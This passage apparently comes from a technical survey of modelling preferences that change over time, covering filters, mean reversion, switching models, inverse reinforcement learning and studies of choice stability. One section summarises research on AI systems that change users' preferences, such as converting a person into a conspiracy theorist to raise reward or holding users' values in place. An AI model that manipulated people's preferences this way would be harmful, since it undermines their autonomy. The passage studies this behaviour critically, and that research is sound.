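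The same is true for the stock index. Fasano and colleagues predicted the next 202 openings with the "optimal" filter in 2019 and with the lookahead filter, whose error is less than half as large, in 2021. They reported the same success rate both times, 66.34 percent. Counting correct predictions is even less sensitive than log loss, because a forecast of 51 percent counts the same as one of 99 percent.

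Fitting the parameters can also hide a poor approximation. Duffield and colleagues chose the step size in Elo's rule that best fit the training results. A well-chosen step size can make up for some of what the rule leaves out, so the observer should not read it as a measure of how fast skills change.

Small errors matter more when the observer estimates the drift variance, because they can add up over the whole record, as Frazier and colleagues warned. If an approximation favors the wrong value by 0.001 in natural log likelihood per choice, it favors that value by a factor of about 150 after 5,000 choices.

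They also matter for questions about strong preferences. After tea in week 1, the exact belief and the Gaussian with the same mean and variance both give a 67 percent chance of tea next time if tastes are fixed. But the probability that d is below −2, so that the agent would nearly always choose coffee, is about 1 in 1,900 under the exact belief and about 1 in 1,050 under the Gaussian.

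## Since 2019: other models of how utility changes

An exact posterior is exact only under the assumed transition model. Most of the comparisons so far assumed a Gaussian random walk, which suits a person whose tastes change gradually but not one whose tastes change suddenly or with the seasons. Duffield and colleagues set out a general form that allows any transition model, so an observer can replace the random walk and keep the predict and update steps, although the computation may become harder.

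### Mean reversion

A small change to the random walk adds a pull toward a baseline μ:

d_t = μ + a·(d_{t−1} − μ) + e_t,

where a lies between 0 and 1. In continuous time this is the *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, named after two physicists who studied it in 1930. It encodes the belief that people have a settled taste and that departures from it, such as a fad or a month of bad coffee, wear off.

In the tea example, if μ is 0, e_t still has a weekly variance of 0.25, and a = √0.75 ≈ 0.866, the variance of d stays at 1 while the observer sees no choices, because 0.75·1 + 0.25 = 1. A departure from the baseline then halves in about five weeks.

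The two models give different distributions for d after a long gap in the record. Suppose the agent takes tea in week 1 and the observer sees no choices for the next 52 weeks. Under the random walk, the mean of d is still 0.564 and the variance has grown to 0.682 + 13, or about 13.7. Under mean reversion, the mean is almost exactly 0 and the variance is back to 1. The forecasts of the next choice are close, at 56 percent for tea under the random walk and 50 percent under mean reversion. But the random walk again makes extreme tastes too likely. The probability that the agent would now choose the same drink at least 98 percent of the time is 59 percent under the random walk and less than 5 percent under mean reversion.

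Mean reversion and the random walk give similar estimates from one week to the next. After a choice of tea and then one of coffee, the mean of d for week 2 is −0.106 under mean reversion and −0.147 under the random walk. An observer who assumes mean reversion is more certain of d before the second choice, and so gives that choice less weight.

All the quantities are still jointly normal before the observer sees any choices, so the approximations for the random walk and the exact posterior of 2019 still apply. The observer now has two more numbers to learn, a and μ. If the observer doesn't know the baseline, one remedy is to split d into a fixed part and a mean-reverting part, each with variance 1/2. Then if the observer sees one choice of tea and nothing more for a year, the chance of tea is still 58 percent, because the choice was partly evidence about the fixed part.

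Mean reversion is a poor model of permanent changes. If someone gives up coffee for good and no more choices are recorded after that, the observer will expect the old taste to return.

### Momentum, seasons and several speeds

Maystre and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which are more general. The observer chooses a kernel, which gives the covariance of the utility differences at any two dates. The Wiener kernel produces the random walk, and the table lists four others, each with variance 1.

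| Kind of change | Covariance of d at dates r weeks apart | Hidden numbers per week |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reversion | 0.866^r | 1 |
| Smooth change (Matérn kernel) | (1 + 0.173·r)·exp(−0.173·r) | 2 |
| Baseline plus yearly cycle | ½ + ½·cos(2πr/52) | 3 |
| Very smooth change (squared exponential) | exp(−r²/200) | No finite number |

Under a smooth process, a taste that has been changing tends to keep changing in the same direction. Suppose the observer knew that d was 0.4 last week and 0.5 this week. The best guess for next week is 0.5 under the random walk, 0.43 under mean reversion, and 0.57 under the Matérn kernel in the table. A smooth process suits a person who is acquiring a taste for something or slowly losing one.

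The yearly cycle suits a person who likes hot chocolate each January. Utilities a year apart have a correlation of 1, and utilities half a year apart have a correlation of 0. A choice from last January is therefore as informative about this January as a choice made this January, while a choice from last July carries no information about it. Neither the random walk nor mean reversion can represent this, because in both models a choice only becomes less relevant with time.

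An observer can model utility that changes at several speeds by adding covariances together, for example one for a fixed baseline, one for slow drift over years and one for moods that fade within days.

Some kernels avoid the usual cubic growth in computation because a few hidden numbers contain all the past information needed to predict the future. For the Matérn kernel in the table, these numbers are d and its rate of change. For the yearly cycle, the three numbers are the baseline and two that behave like the coordinates of a clock hand turning 1/52 of a circle each week. The observer can run a filter on these numbers, as Maystre and colleagues do for players. The squared exponential kernel has no such finite description, so the observer has to approximate it or accept the cubic growth.

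The main drawback of this flexibility is that pairwise choices provide little information about the kernel. For example, an observer who has seen choices from only one autumn cannot tell a yearly cycle from a lasting trend.

### Sudden switches

If the agent's d falls from 2 to −2 in one week, perhaps after a bout of food poisoning, that step is eight times as long as a typical one under the random walk, and the filter will take several weeks to catch up. A model with switches makes such a jump unremarkable. In its simplest form, the agent keeps the same d with probability 1 − h each week, and with probability h draws a completely new one from the prior:

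p(d_t | d_{t−1}) = (1 − h)·(no change) + h·phi(d_t).

This assumes that tastes stay fixed for long stretches and that choices made before a switch give the observer no information about tastes after it.

The number of possible histories doubles every week, since the agent either switched or didn't. After a year there are 2⁵¹, or more than two million billion. But because a switch resets d completely, the choices before the latest switch carry no information about the present. The observer only needs to know how long ago that switch was, which leaves 52 possibilities. For each possible length of the current run, the observer keeps a probability and the numbers of teas and coffees since the run began. Each week:

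1. Every run continues with probability 1 − h, and a new, empty run receives probability h.
2. Each run's probability is multiplied by the chance it gave to the choice the agent made. With a teas and b coffees in the run, the chance of tea is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2), as in the fixed model.
3. The observer rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

If h = 0.1 and someone chooses tea and then coffee, the probability that a switch occurred between the two choices is 14 percent, and the probability that they choose tea in week 3 is 48 percent.

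Suppose the agent chooses tea for forty weeks and then changes to coffee, with h = 0.02. We compare only two histories, one with no switch and one with a switch just after week 40. The first coffee raises the probability of the switch from 2 to 30 percent, the second to 86 percent and the third to more than 98 percent. After three coffees, the chance of another is 80 percent given the switch, compared with 9 percent under the fixed model.

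The work per choice grows in proportion to the length of the record, though an observer can drop runs whose probability has become negligible. The bigger limitation is that the method relies on each switch replacing d entirely. If a switch instead shifts d by a large random amount, earlier choices stay relevant and all 2⁵¹ histories matter again, so the observer has to merge similar histories or discard unlikely ones.

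In the reset model, an old taste can also return only by coincidence. A Markov chain over a few recurring utility functions lets old tastes return regularly. If the observer knows the functions, the forward algorithm directly computes the observer's belief about which one is current. Otherwise, the observer has to learn the functions and the switches together.

### Rewards inferred from behavior

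Most recent work on that problem comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a *reward function* from what an agent does. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent acts to collect reward over time. The evidence is a sequence of actions, such as a path through a maze, rather than a set of pairwise choices, so the likelihood has to account for planning. But the transition models would work equally well with pairwise choices.

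Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, describe the main method with smooth change. In *dynamic inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ashwood and colleagues proposed in 2022, the reward at time t is

r_t(s) = w_1(t)·g_1(s) + … + w_K(t)·g_K(s),

where each "goal map" g gives a value to every location s, and each weight w(t) follows a Gaussian random walk. An animal's interest in water can thus fade gradually while its interest in shelter grows. Ashwood and colleagues had fatigue, satiation and curiosity in mind.

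Zhu and colleagues propose *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, in which an animal has K complete reward functions and switches between them according to a Markov chain. Given the current reward functions, the method computes the probability that each was active at each step, using forward and backward passes over the record. It then uses the results to refit the reward functions and the switching probabilities, and repeats. It gives probabilities for which function was active at each step, but only a single best estimate of each function.

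Zhu and colleagues tested the switching model on mice that ran through a dark labyrinth of 127 locations for seven hours. For ten thirsty mice, two reward functions scored best on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. One rewarded going straight to the water, and the other rewarded returning to the entrance and staying there. The switching model predicted held-out paths better than a model in which rewards change smoothly, and the researchers conclude that a step function describes such changes better.

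Part of their method's advantage doesn't come from letting the reward function change. In a simulated test, it predicted better even when both methods used a single fixed reward function, which they attribute to a more accurate way of solving for the reward. In the labyrinth, each method's gain from adding reward functions is therefore more informative than the gap between the methods. That gain was large for the switching model and small for the smooth one, so the evidence from these thirsty mice still favors switches.

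Their last experiment comes closest to pairwise choice. Nine mice chose repeatedly between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water, and the researchers moved the water to the other side once a mouse was doing well. Three reward functions fitted the data. Under the first, mice mostly stayed with a spout after a success and switched after a failure, and they chose correctly 86 percent of the time. Under the second, they acted at random after failures and chose correctly 64 percent of the time. Under the third, they kept alternating and chose correctly 56 percent of the time. Presumably the mice wanted water throughout, so the changes in "reward" look more like changes in strategy or attention. A fitted utility function may therefore not represent the chooser's tastes.

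Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue against hard switches. A single label at each moment creates artificial boundaries, and it cannot describe a mouse that grooms and turns at the same time. They build behavior from shared components whose weights can vary smoothly, and several components can be active at once. A reward function follows from the same components:

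r(s, a, t) = φ(s, a)·w(t),

where φ(s, a) lists the components' values for action a in situation s. Computing w(t) requires the value of the agent's future, which is tractable only when situations and actions are discrete. They therefore checked the recovered rewards only in discrete experiments. Their case for continuity rests on how animals move, and an animal can move smoothly between two goals that switch abruptly.

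A third approach assumes as little change as possible. Infinitely many reward functions explain the same behavior. For example, an agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. The ambiguity is worse if rewards can also change at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) therefore look for the reward sequence that fits the behavior exactly with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the record, extending each interval as far as one constant reward can explain it before starting a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time, although finding the sparsest solution is hard in general.

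The method needs the probability of every action in every situation at every step, known or estimated from many demonstrations. An observer who sees one drink a week has neither these probabilities nor enough data to estimate them. The method also returns a single sequence of rewards, without probabilities for the alternatives, so it is best seen as a rule for choosing among explanations that fit equally well.

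Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, let the reward jump according to a slow Markov chain that the observer doesn't know. The observer watches learners move toward higher reward and sees noisy measurements of the reward function's slope, which are far more informative than choices. The algorithm uses these measurements to generate points that are densest where the reward is high. Its step size never shrinks, so it keeps adjusting after a jump, much as Elo does with a constant K. They analyze jumps that are slower than the algorithm, equally fast, and faster. The distribution of the points reflects the reward function, not the observer's uncertainty about it.

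### Habit and context

In all these models, tastes change for reasons the observer can't see. Sometimes the cause is in the record. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) models users who choose repeatedly between two options. The chance of choosing the first depends on the share it has had of the user's past choices, weighted by their intensity, through a function that never decreases. A related process, the *elephant random walk*, uses a straight line for this function. For example, the rule might be

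P(tea) = 0.1 + 0.8·(share of tea so far).

The model assumes that people form habits by choosing. After the agent chooses tea once, it has a 90 percent chance of choosing tea again. An observer who applied the probit rule would need d = 1.28 to explain this, although the agent's only trait is a tendency to repeat its choices. The model has no hidden quantity to track, but it violates the assumption that this week's choice depends only on this week's utility.

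Circumstances are another visible cause of changes in utility. Suppose a context model sets the utility difference d to b + s in a warm week and b − s in a cold one, where b and s are stable traits of the person, independent with variance 1/2 each. The utility differences in warm and cold weeks are then uncorrelated. If the agent takes tea in a warm week and coffee in a cold one, the observer expects tea with probability 2/3 in the next warm week and 1/3 in the next cold one. The random walk gives tea a probability of 46 percent in week 3 whatever the weather. The drawback of the context model is that the observer has to record the right circumstances, and each additional one adds an unknown.

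Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, take up the case in which the effect of the circumstances is unknown. Their method, *Dynamic Preference Inference*, is for an artificial agent with several objectives, whose weights ω_t follow

ω_t ~ p(ω_t | ω_{t−1}, ξ_t).

Here ξ_t stands for situational factors such as urgency, danger or lack of energy. Their running illustration is a person in a queue who waits patiently at first and cuts in as time runs out. The formula is only a motivation, however, because the method never models ξ_t or uses the previous weights. At each step it starts from the same standard normal prior and updates it using the last three states. Weights count as more probable if they favor the objectives that currently promise high returns:

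p(evidence | ω_t) ∝ exp(β·ω_t·G_t),

where G_t lists the expected return on each objective. A neural network learns to output a Gaussian approximation to the resulting belief, by maximizing an evidence lower bound.

In a simulated queue, the agent got its food in 40 percent of episodes, against 25 percent for the best of the other methods in the main comparison. In a maze with sudden deadlines, hazards and energy shortages, it reached the goal in 59 percent of episodes, and no other method in that comparison did so in more than about 1 percent. These results show that reweighting goals helps an agent act in a changing environment. They provide little evidence about inferring anyone else's tastes, because the agent infers its own weights without using anyone's choices. To infer a person's weights, an observer would have to replace the returns in the likelihood with that person's choices.

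### Forgetting as a transition model

Using only the last three states is a common but crude way of handling change. An observer who fits the fixed model to only the last L choices in effect assumes that tastes did not change during those L weeks and that everything earlier is irrelevant. Tian and colleagues describe a less abrupt method, a 2013 scheme by Cattelan, Varin and Firth that combines a player's previous level with the latest results.

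How long should the window be? Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, derive an answer for an artificial agent that has to infer the weights its user puts on several objectives. At each step, the weights move a fraction ρ of the way toward a freshly drawn target. With a history of length L, the average error in the inferred weights is at most

A/√L + ((L + 1)/2)·√2·ρ,

where A measures how noisy the evidence is. The first term falls as the history gets longer, because noise averages out. The second grows, because old evidence describes old weights. Balancing the two gives a best length proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3), with an error proportional to A^(2/3)·ρ^(1/3). If the weights drift eight times as fast, the best history is a quarter as long and the error bound doubles.

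The derivation assumes that error falls as 1/√L when the weights are fixed, and it minimizes an upper bound, which need not have its minimum where the true error does. The second term also covers the worst case, in which every step goes in the same direction. A random walk partly cancels itself, and the answer changes. If the agent reported d every week with noise variance 1, and d had drift variance q, the average of the last L reports would have an error variance of roughly

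1/L + q·L/3,

which is smallest at L = √(3/q). The best window is then inversely proportional to the typical step √q. With steps a tenth as large, the window should be ten times as long, while the two-thirds rule would make it less than five times as long. An observer who wants to set a window by such a rule therefore has to decide first whether tastes tend to move steadily or at random.

For the tea drinker's drift of 0.25, the best window is four weeks, with an error variance of 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the Kalman filter on the same reports. A window is thus somewhat less accurate, but it is very simple to implement, and L weeks after a sudden switch it no longer contains any reports from before the switch.

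Bui and Huynh's agent also receives a statement of the user's current weights, which may be noisy or out of date. It combines this statement with its own inference, relying more on the statement when the inference is uncertain. In simulated tasks with drifting weights and cost limits, it earned higher returns than the methods they compared it with. An observer of people could do something similar when it can ask them about their weights. Bui and Huynh inferred weights from records of rewards and costs, so the error constant A still has to be worked out for pairwise choices.

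### When the observer changes the utility

An observer who also acts can cause the change it is trying to track. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this into the transition model. In their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the rule for the next step is

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI system's action, and θ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

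This is a modest extension for inference alone. If an app recommends tea and each recommendation raises d by 0.1, the observer adds 0.1 to the mean in the predict step. But if the size of the effect is unknown and the app recommends tea every week, the observer can't separate the effect from a trend that would have happened anyway.

It is harder to decide what the system should aim for. A system that treats utility as fixed tries to maximize total reward, but because the reward function changes, the result depends on which θ is used to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks maximize *real-time reward*, which evaluates each moment using the person's current θ. Developers who learn a reward function once and then train on it may be maximizing *initial reward*, which evaluates every moment using the first θ.

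Their example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone earns 0. So a system that maximizes real-time reward converts him, even though nobody told it to change his mind. A system that maximizes initial reward leaves the natural Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when that system learns his reward function, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he drifts away.

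Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. Once he becomes one, he dislikes the life and scores each further step at −10. A system that optimizes his initial reward would encourage him to keep writing for as long as it runs.

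A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since the payoff comes later. But it may serve clickbait, because it ignores the later loss of trust.

The observer's estimate can itself become a cause. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people with personal AI assistants. The assistant's model M of a user's values V is a moving average, and the user's values are pulled back toward it:

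M_{t+1} = (1 − λ)·M_t + λ·V_t, and the change in V includes α·(M_t − V_t).

Values also respond to friends, to random exploration and to an environment that drifts and occasionally jumps. Suppose a user starts with V = M = 0, the environment suddenly favors a value of 1, and the user closes a tenth of the remaining gap each step. Without the assistant, V reaches 0.65 after ten steps. With the assistant, at α = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, V reaches only 0.21. The gap between V and M is then about 0.15, so the assistant's model looks fairly accurate, partly because the assistant is holding the user back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They find that strong, unchanging alignment of this kind risks locking values in, and that a more adaptive form reduces the risk.

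Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when utility changes.

| Objective | Which reward function scores the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
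| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out help in improving on them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave little but inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, one step ahead | Allows quick influence and limits ability |
| Privileged | One that somebody selects as correct | Somebody has to select it |
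| Unambiguous benefit | All reachable ones, none worse off than under inaction | May leave only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues find that each objective either can reward influence the person wouldn't want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. ParetoUD, the last objective and their own proposal, shows this excess of caution most clearly. In Bob's case, any exposure harms the natural Bob and no policy is more restrained than inaction, so the system can only do nothing. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

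The analysis assumes that the system knows all the reward functions and exactly how they change, so better inference would not remove the problem. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A good filter would detect that her utility for fast food has risen, but even a precise posterior over her present utility would not determine whether the assistant should place the order.

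## Has the utility changed, or was the choice noisy?

When the tea drinker chooses coffee in week 2, their taste may have changed, or it may have stayed the same and the choice was noisy. How much weight the filter gives each explanation depends on the drift variance, which the example fixed at 0.25. An observer of a real person has to learn the drift variance from the person's choices, and some kinds of change in utility don't affect those choices at all.

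### Changes that choices cannot reveal

Choices depend only on differences in utility, so an illness that lowered the utility of every drink by the same amount would not change how the agent chooses between drinks. The observer could detect the loss only if the choices included an option the illness didn't affect, such as having no drink.

The scale is just as hard to determine. If someone chose tea over coffee 84 percent of the time last year and 98 percent this year, the utility gap d may have risen from 1 to 2, or it may have stayed at 1 while the noise fell by half. These choices don't show whether the person has come to care more or has become more decisive. Adding options helps only if the utility gaps change by different proportions. If tea is chosen over coffee more often while choices between coffee and water stay the same, a general fall in noise can't be the reason.

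### Reversals and the time between them

A reversed choice is weak evidence that a person's utility function has changed. Someone whose probability of picking tea stays fixed at p gives different answers on two occasions with probability 2·p·(1 − p), which is about 6 percent for p = 0.97 and 20 percent for p = 0.89.

Drift shows in how reversals become more common as the gap between the two occasions grows. In the tea example, averaged over the prior for d, the chance of a reversal is

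1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the noisy utility differences x on the two occasions. The table counts the gap from week 1. Its last row uses the mean-reverting model from the previous section, with the same weekly variance.

| Model of change | 1 week apart | 10 weeks apart | 52 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Random walk | 34.4% | 39.2% | 44.2% |
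| Mean reversion | 35.7% | 46.2% | 50.0% |

Under the random walk, tastes become more extreme over time, so the reversal rate depends on the starting week. Two choices a week apart reverse 34 percent of the time at the start of the record but only 12 percent a year later. An observer who ignored this effect might conclude that the agent's tastes had become more stable.

Memory can also produce a rising curve. People who remember what they answered last time may repeat it to be consistent, and they remember less as the gap grows. An experimenter can reduce this effect by disguising the repeated question.

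### Estimating the drift variance

Glickman's method weighs candidate drift variances by their marginal likelihood, which uses all of this information at once. Without drift, each three-week sequence with two choices of one drink and one of the other has probability 1/12, or 0.083. With a drift variance of 0.25, tea followed by two coffees has probability 0.093, while tea, coffee and tea again has probability 0.079. A switch that lasts therefore raises the odds of drift by 12 percent, and one that is reversed the next week lowers them by 6 percent.

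A single person's record can distinguish a changed utility from noisy choices if the change is large and lasting. The fixed model gives forty weeks of tea followed by ten of coffee a probability of about 2 in a trillion. In the model with a 2 percent chance of a sudden switch each week, the probability of those same choices together with a single switch, after week 40, is almost nine million times as high.

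Slow drift is much harder to detect. Suppose 2,000 people each choose between tea and coffee twice, with a gap of one week for half of them and ten weeks for the other half. Suppose also that the reversals match the random walk's predictions exactly, with 344 in the one-week group and 392 in the ten-week group. The best fixed model predicts 368 in each. These data are only 12 times as probable under the random walk as under that fixed model, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The ten-week group alone would provide no evidence of drift, because a fixed model with slightly weaker preferences (a prior variance of 0.5 instead of 1) also predicts 392 reversals.

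### Detergent, week by week

Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004), in *Modeling Parametric Evolution in a Random Utility Framework*, estimated such variances from supermarket data on 492 households' choices among four liquid detergents over 96 weeks. As in the study by Lachaab and colleagues, each household's weights were the sum of a shared average that could change over time and a fixed personal deviation. Three of the six weights were for the brands, and the other three were for advertising features, store displays and price.

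On the first 90 weeks, the log marginal likelihood was −3,436 for fixed weights, −3,351 for separate weights in each ten-week block, −3,069 for a random walk, and −3,039 for a model in which each weight reverted to its own long-run mean. The last model had the highest value. Because it beat the block model, the weights seem to have moved within the blocks as well as between them.

Independent noise in each household's choices can't easily explain this, because it mostly averages out over the 70 or so purchases in a typical week. Something shifted many households' choices together, but it may not have been a change in taste. An advertising campaign or empty shelf missing from the data would have the same effect. The estimates point toward such a cause, because the changes in the weights faded quickly, much like noise shared by a whole population. A departure of the price weight from its usual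 level shrank to about 30 percent of its size after one week and 9 percent after two. For three of the six weights, Kim and colleagues found no clear carryover from one week to the next.

The estimated variances are also hard to compare across studies. Kim and colleagues estimated a weekly variance of 2.2 for the weight of the first brand relative to the fourth, or about 0.67 in the tea example's units. Lachaab and colleagues found 0.04 per month for a similar quantity. Most of the difference may come from the transition model. Weekly shocks that fade can be large without changing tastes much over time, while the steps of a random walk accumulate. The prior could also have contributed, since Kim and colleagues gave these variances a prior mean of 100.

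They admit that their estimate of the marginal likelihood lacks some of the usual statistical guarantees, and such estimates tend to overrate flexible models, so predictions are a safer test. On the 318 purchases of the last six weeks, the mean-reverting model beat the fixed one by 6.7 log units, giving the average purchase about 2 percent more probability. It also predicted better in all five tests in which they fitted both models to the first 50 to 70 weeks and predicted the rest.

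Tracking current tastes can't account for much of that gain, because the model's forecasts return almost to the long-run means within two or three weeks. Better estimates of the long-run means probably helped. An observer who ignores change treats it as extra noise, and so underestimates utilities measured in units of noise. For example, if d varies around 1 with variance 1, the agent takes tea 76 percent of the time, and a fixed model would estimate d at 0.71. Similarly, the fixed detergent model's estimates of how much households differ were 18 to 32 percent smaller than the mean-reverting model's.

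### Apartments on a 100-point scale

Preferences can shift within a single questionnaire. DeSarbo, Lehmann and Hollman (2004), in *Modeling Dynamic Effects in Repeated-Measures Experiments Involving Preference/Choice*, asked 162 business students to rate 27 imaginary apartments from descriptions of ten features, including rent, size and safety. They used 27 orders, so that each apartment appeared equally often at every position. If the weights students give the features differ between early and late ratings, the apartments are therefore not the cause.

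They then tried every way of cutting the sequence into stretches with separate weights, and chose among them using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The chosen division had one break, after the eighth apartment. One step up on the three-step safety scale was worth 4.75 points before the break and 6.73 after it, while the value of a step up in size fell from 6.71 to 4.44. Other things being equal, students would have preferred a cheap, unsafe apartment to an expensive, safe one before the break, and the safe one after it.

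The average rating rose by about three points after the break, a shift that pairwise choices would not have shown because it would have left every choice between two apartments the same. The spread of the ratings around the model's predictions, which pairwise choices also don't show, barely changed (21.7 points before and 21.2 after), so a general change in noise is unlikely to explain the new weights. Both conclusions assume that students used the 100-point scale in the same way throughout.

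The significance test overstates the evidence for the break, because DeSarbo and colleagues used the same data to choose where the break falls, as they acknowledge. On three further apartments, the later weights predicted ratings at the end of the survey slightly better than the early weights did (an error of 16.8 against 17.5). The early weights were better at the beginning, by a smaller margin.

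If the shift is real, the students may have been discovering what they wanted, as in adaptive utility, getting used to the task, or getting tired and attending to fewer features. The data can't distinguish these causes. The cause matters to anyone using the results, because the later answers would be the better guide if the students were learning, and the earlier ones if they were tiring.

Utility can also change in ways other than a single abrupt break. *Evolutionary Preference/Utility Functions* (DeSarbo, Fong and colleagues, 2005) replaces the single break with a Bayesian dynamic linear model and again applies it to students' preferences for apartments. In simulations, the method recovered several kinds of change. *Dynamic models incorporating individual heterogeneity* extends this approach by letting individuals vary around the shared trend.

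### Who should get the kidney?

In the largest of these studies to repeat identical questions, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and drinks per day. Each session had 60 comparisons, with up to three days between sessions. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

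Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to keep people from recognizing the repeats. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so least often when seven of the eight features favored the same patient.

Fixed preferences with noise can produce these rates. If the rates are how often a person's answers differ when a pair is repeated, the earlier probabilities of 0.97 and 0.89 are enough to produce them. The study's formal measure is the share of answers that match a person's most frequent answer, and by that measure fixed probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.80 would be enough.

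Keswani and colleagues also found that people reversed their choices more often on comparisons that were difficult for them, and argue that the instability is therefore not just random noise. But they count a comparison as difficult when the two options have similar estimated utilities, based on a Bradley-Terry model of the person's other answers. A person with fixed utilities and ordinary noise would also reverse most often on these comparisons. The finding does count against one simple kind of noise, in which a distracted person gives a random answer equally often to every question.

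They next fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed on new comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. Some disagreement is inevitable, since 60 noisy answers can't determine eight weights precisely. Suppose a person's weights never change, and the person would reverse their answers to 18 percent of randomly drawn comparisons. By a standard large-sample approximation, models fitted to two of their sessions would still disagree on about 12 percent of new comparisons. Noisier people would show more disagreement, so the correlation of 0.65 between the instability of people's answers and that of their models is unsurprising.

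A neural network that learned a utility function from one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Noise alone could produce a gap of about this size. The lowest possible error rate is 20 percent for someone who gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time and 6 percent for someone who gives it 94 percent of the time, a difference of 14 percentage points.

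Two findings are harder to explain with fixed preferences. Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was only −0.12. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead it predicted, and the trend was statistically clear for three of the four training sessions. Memory is an unlikely cause, because most of the comparisons were new each time. Growing fatigue could explain the rising errors, since tired people are harder to predict even if their values stay the same, but it explains the falling agreement less naturally. The time between sessions also differed between people, and those who came back late may have been less careful, which could have lowered agreement.

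A direct test would compare how often people reversed their choices within a session and between sessions. The questions asked twice per session make this possible, but the main stability measure pools both kinds of reversal. If people reversed as often within an hour as across two weeks, there would be little reason to suspect that their values changed over that period.

Some people did become more systematic. In the groups with stable answers, the models used fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue or a deliberate simplification, and that an AI system trained on the answers should respect a deliberate simplification but ignore the effects of fatigue. They conclude that researchers should also ask people for their reasons, because choices alone are not enough.

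### How long a choice takes

A second signal is the time a person takes to choose, which takes almost no effort to record. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use it in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* to infer a new person's reward function from a few comparisons. A choice shows which option a person prefers, and response time gives information about how strongly they prefer it, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better.

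The standard account of this is the *diffusion model*. The person accumulates noisy evidence, which moves on average at speed v toward the better option, and chooses when the total reaches a threshold a on either side. In the simplest version,

P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2·a·v)) and average time = (a/v)·tanh(a·v).

Here v measures the strength of the preference and a measures caution. With a = 1 and v = 1, the person picks the better option 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. With a = 2 and v = 0.5, the choices are just as consistent, but the average time is 3.05. You can't distinguish these two cases from choices alone. With response times, you can tell whether someone has become more consistent because their preference is stronger or because they are more cautious. The absolute scale of v and a remains unknown, because multiplying v, a and the noise in the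 evidence by the same number changes neither the choices nor the times.

Sun and colleagues go further and call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but their theorem covers only a one-layer transformer that averages a person's choices and converts the average into a reward function by a fixed linear rule. With a single pair of options and a logistic likelihood, the average is tanh(d/2), where d is the difference in utility between the options. It is 0.46 for a person with d = 1 and 0.76 for a person with d = 2. A linear rule that is right for the first person estimates d as 1.65 for the second, however many choices it uses. A Bayesian observer doesn't have this problem, because the likelihood includes the nonlinear relation between d and the choice probabilities.

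In the diffusion model, the linear rule works once response times are included. The average choice, scored +1 or −1, equals tanh(a·v). Dividing it by the average response time gives v/a, which is proportional to the strength of the preference. Sun and colleagues report large improvements in both simulated and human data.

Response times also reflect reading speed, tiredness and interruptions. In the kidney study, people who took longer on the repeated comparisons gave less stable answers, as the diffusion model predicts for close decisions, but the association was modest. Among people with unstable answers, those whose models also shifted from session to session responded faster than the others, which suggests that some of them were answering carelessly.

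### When beliefs change a preference

Even a lasting change in choices may come from new information rather than a change in taste. A person who switches from coffee to tea may like coffee as much as ever but have read that it raises blood pressure. On the standard view in decision theory, which Dietrich and List (2011) reject, every change of preference comes from new information.

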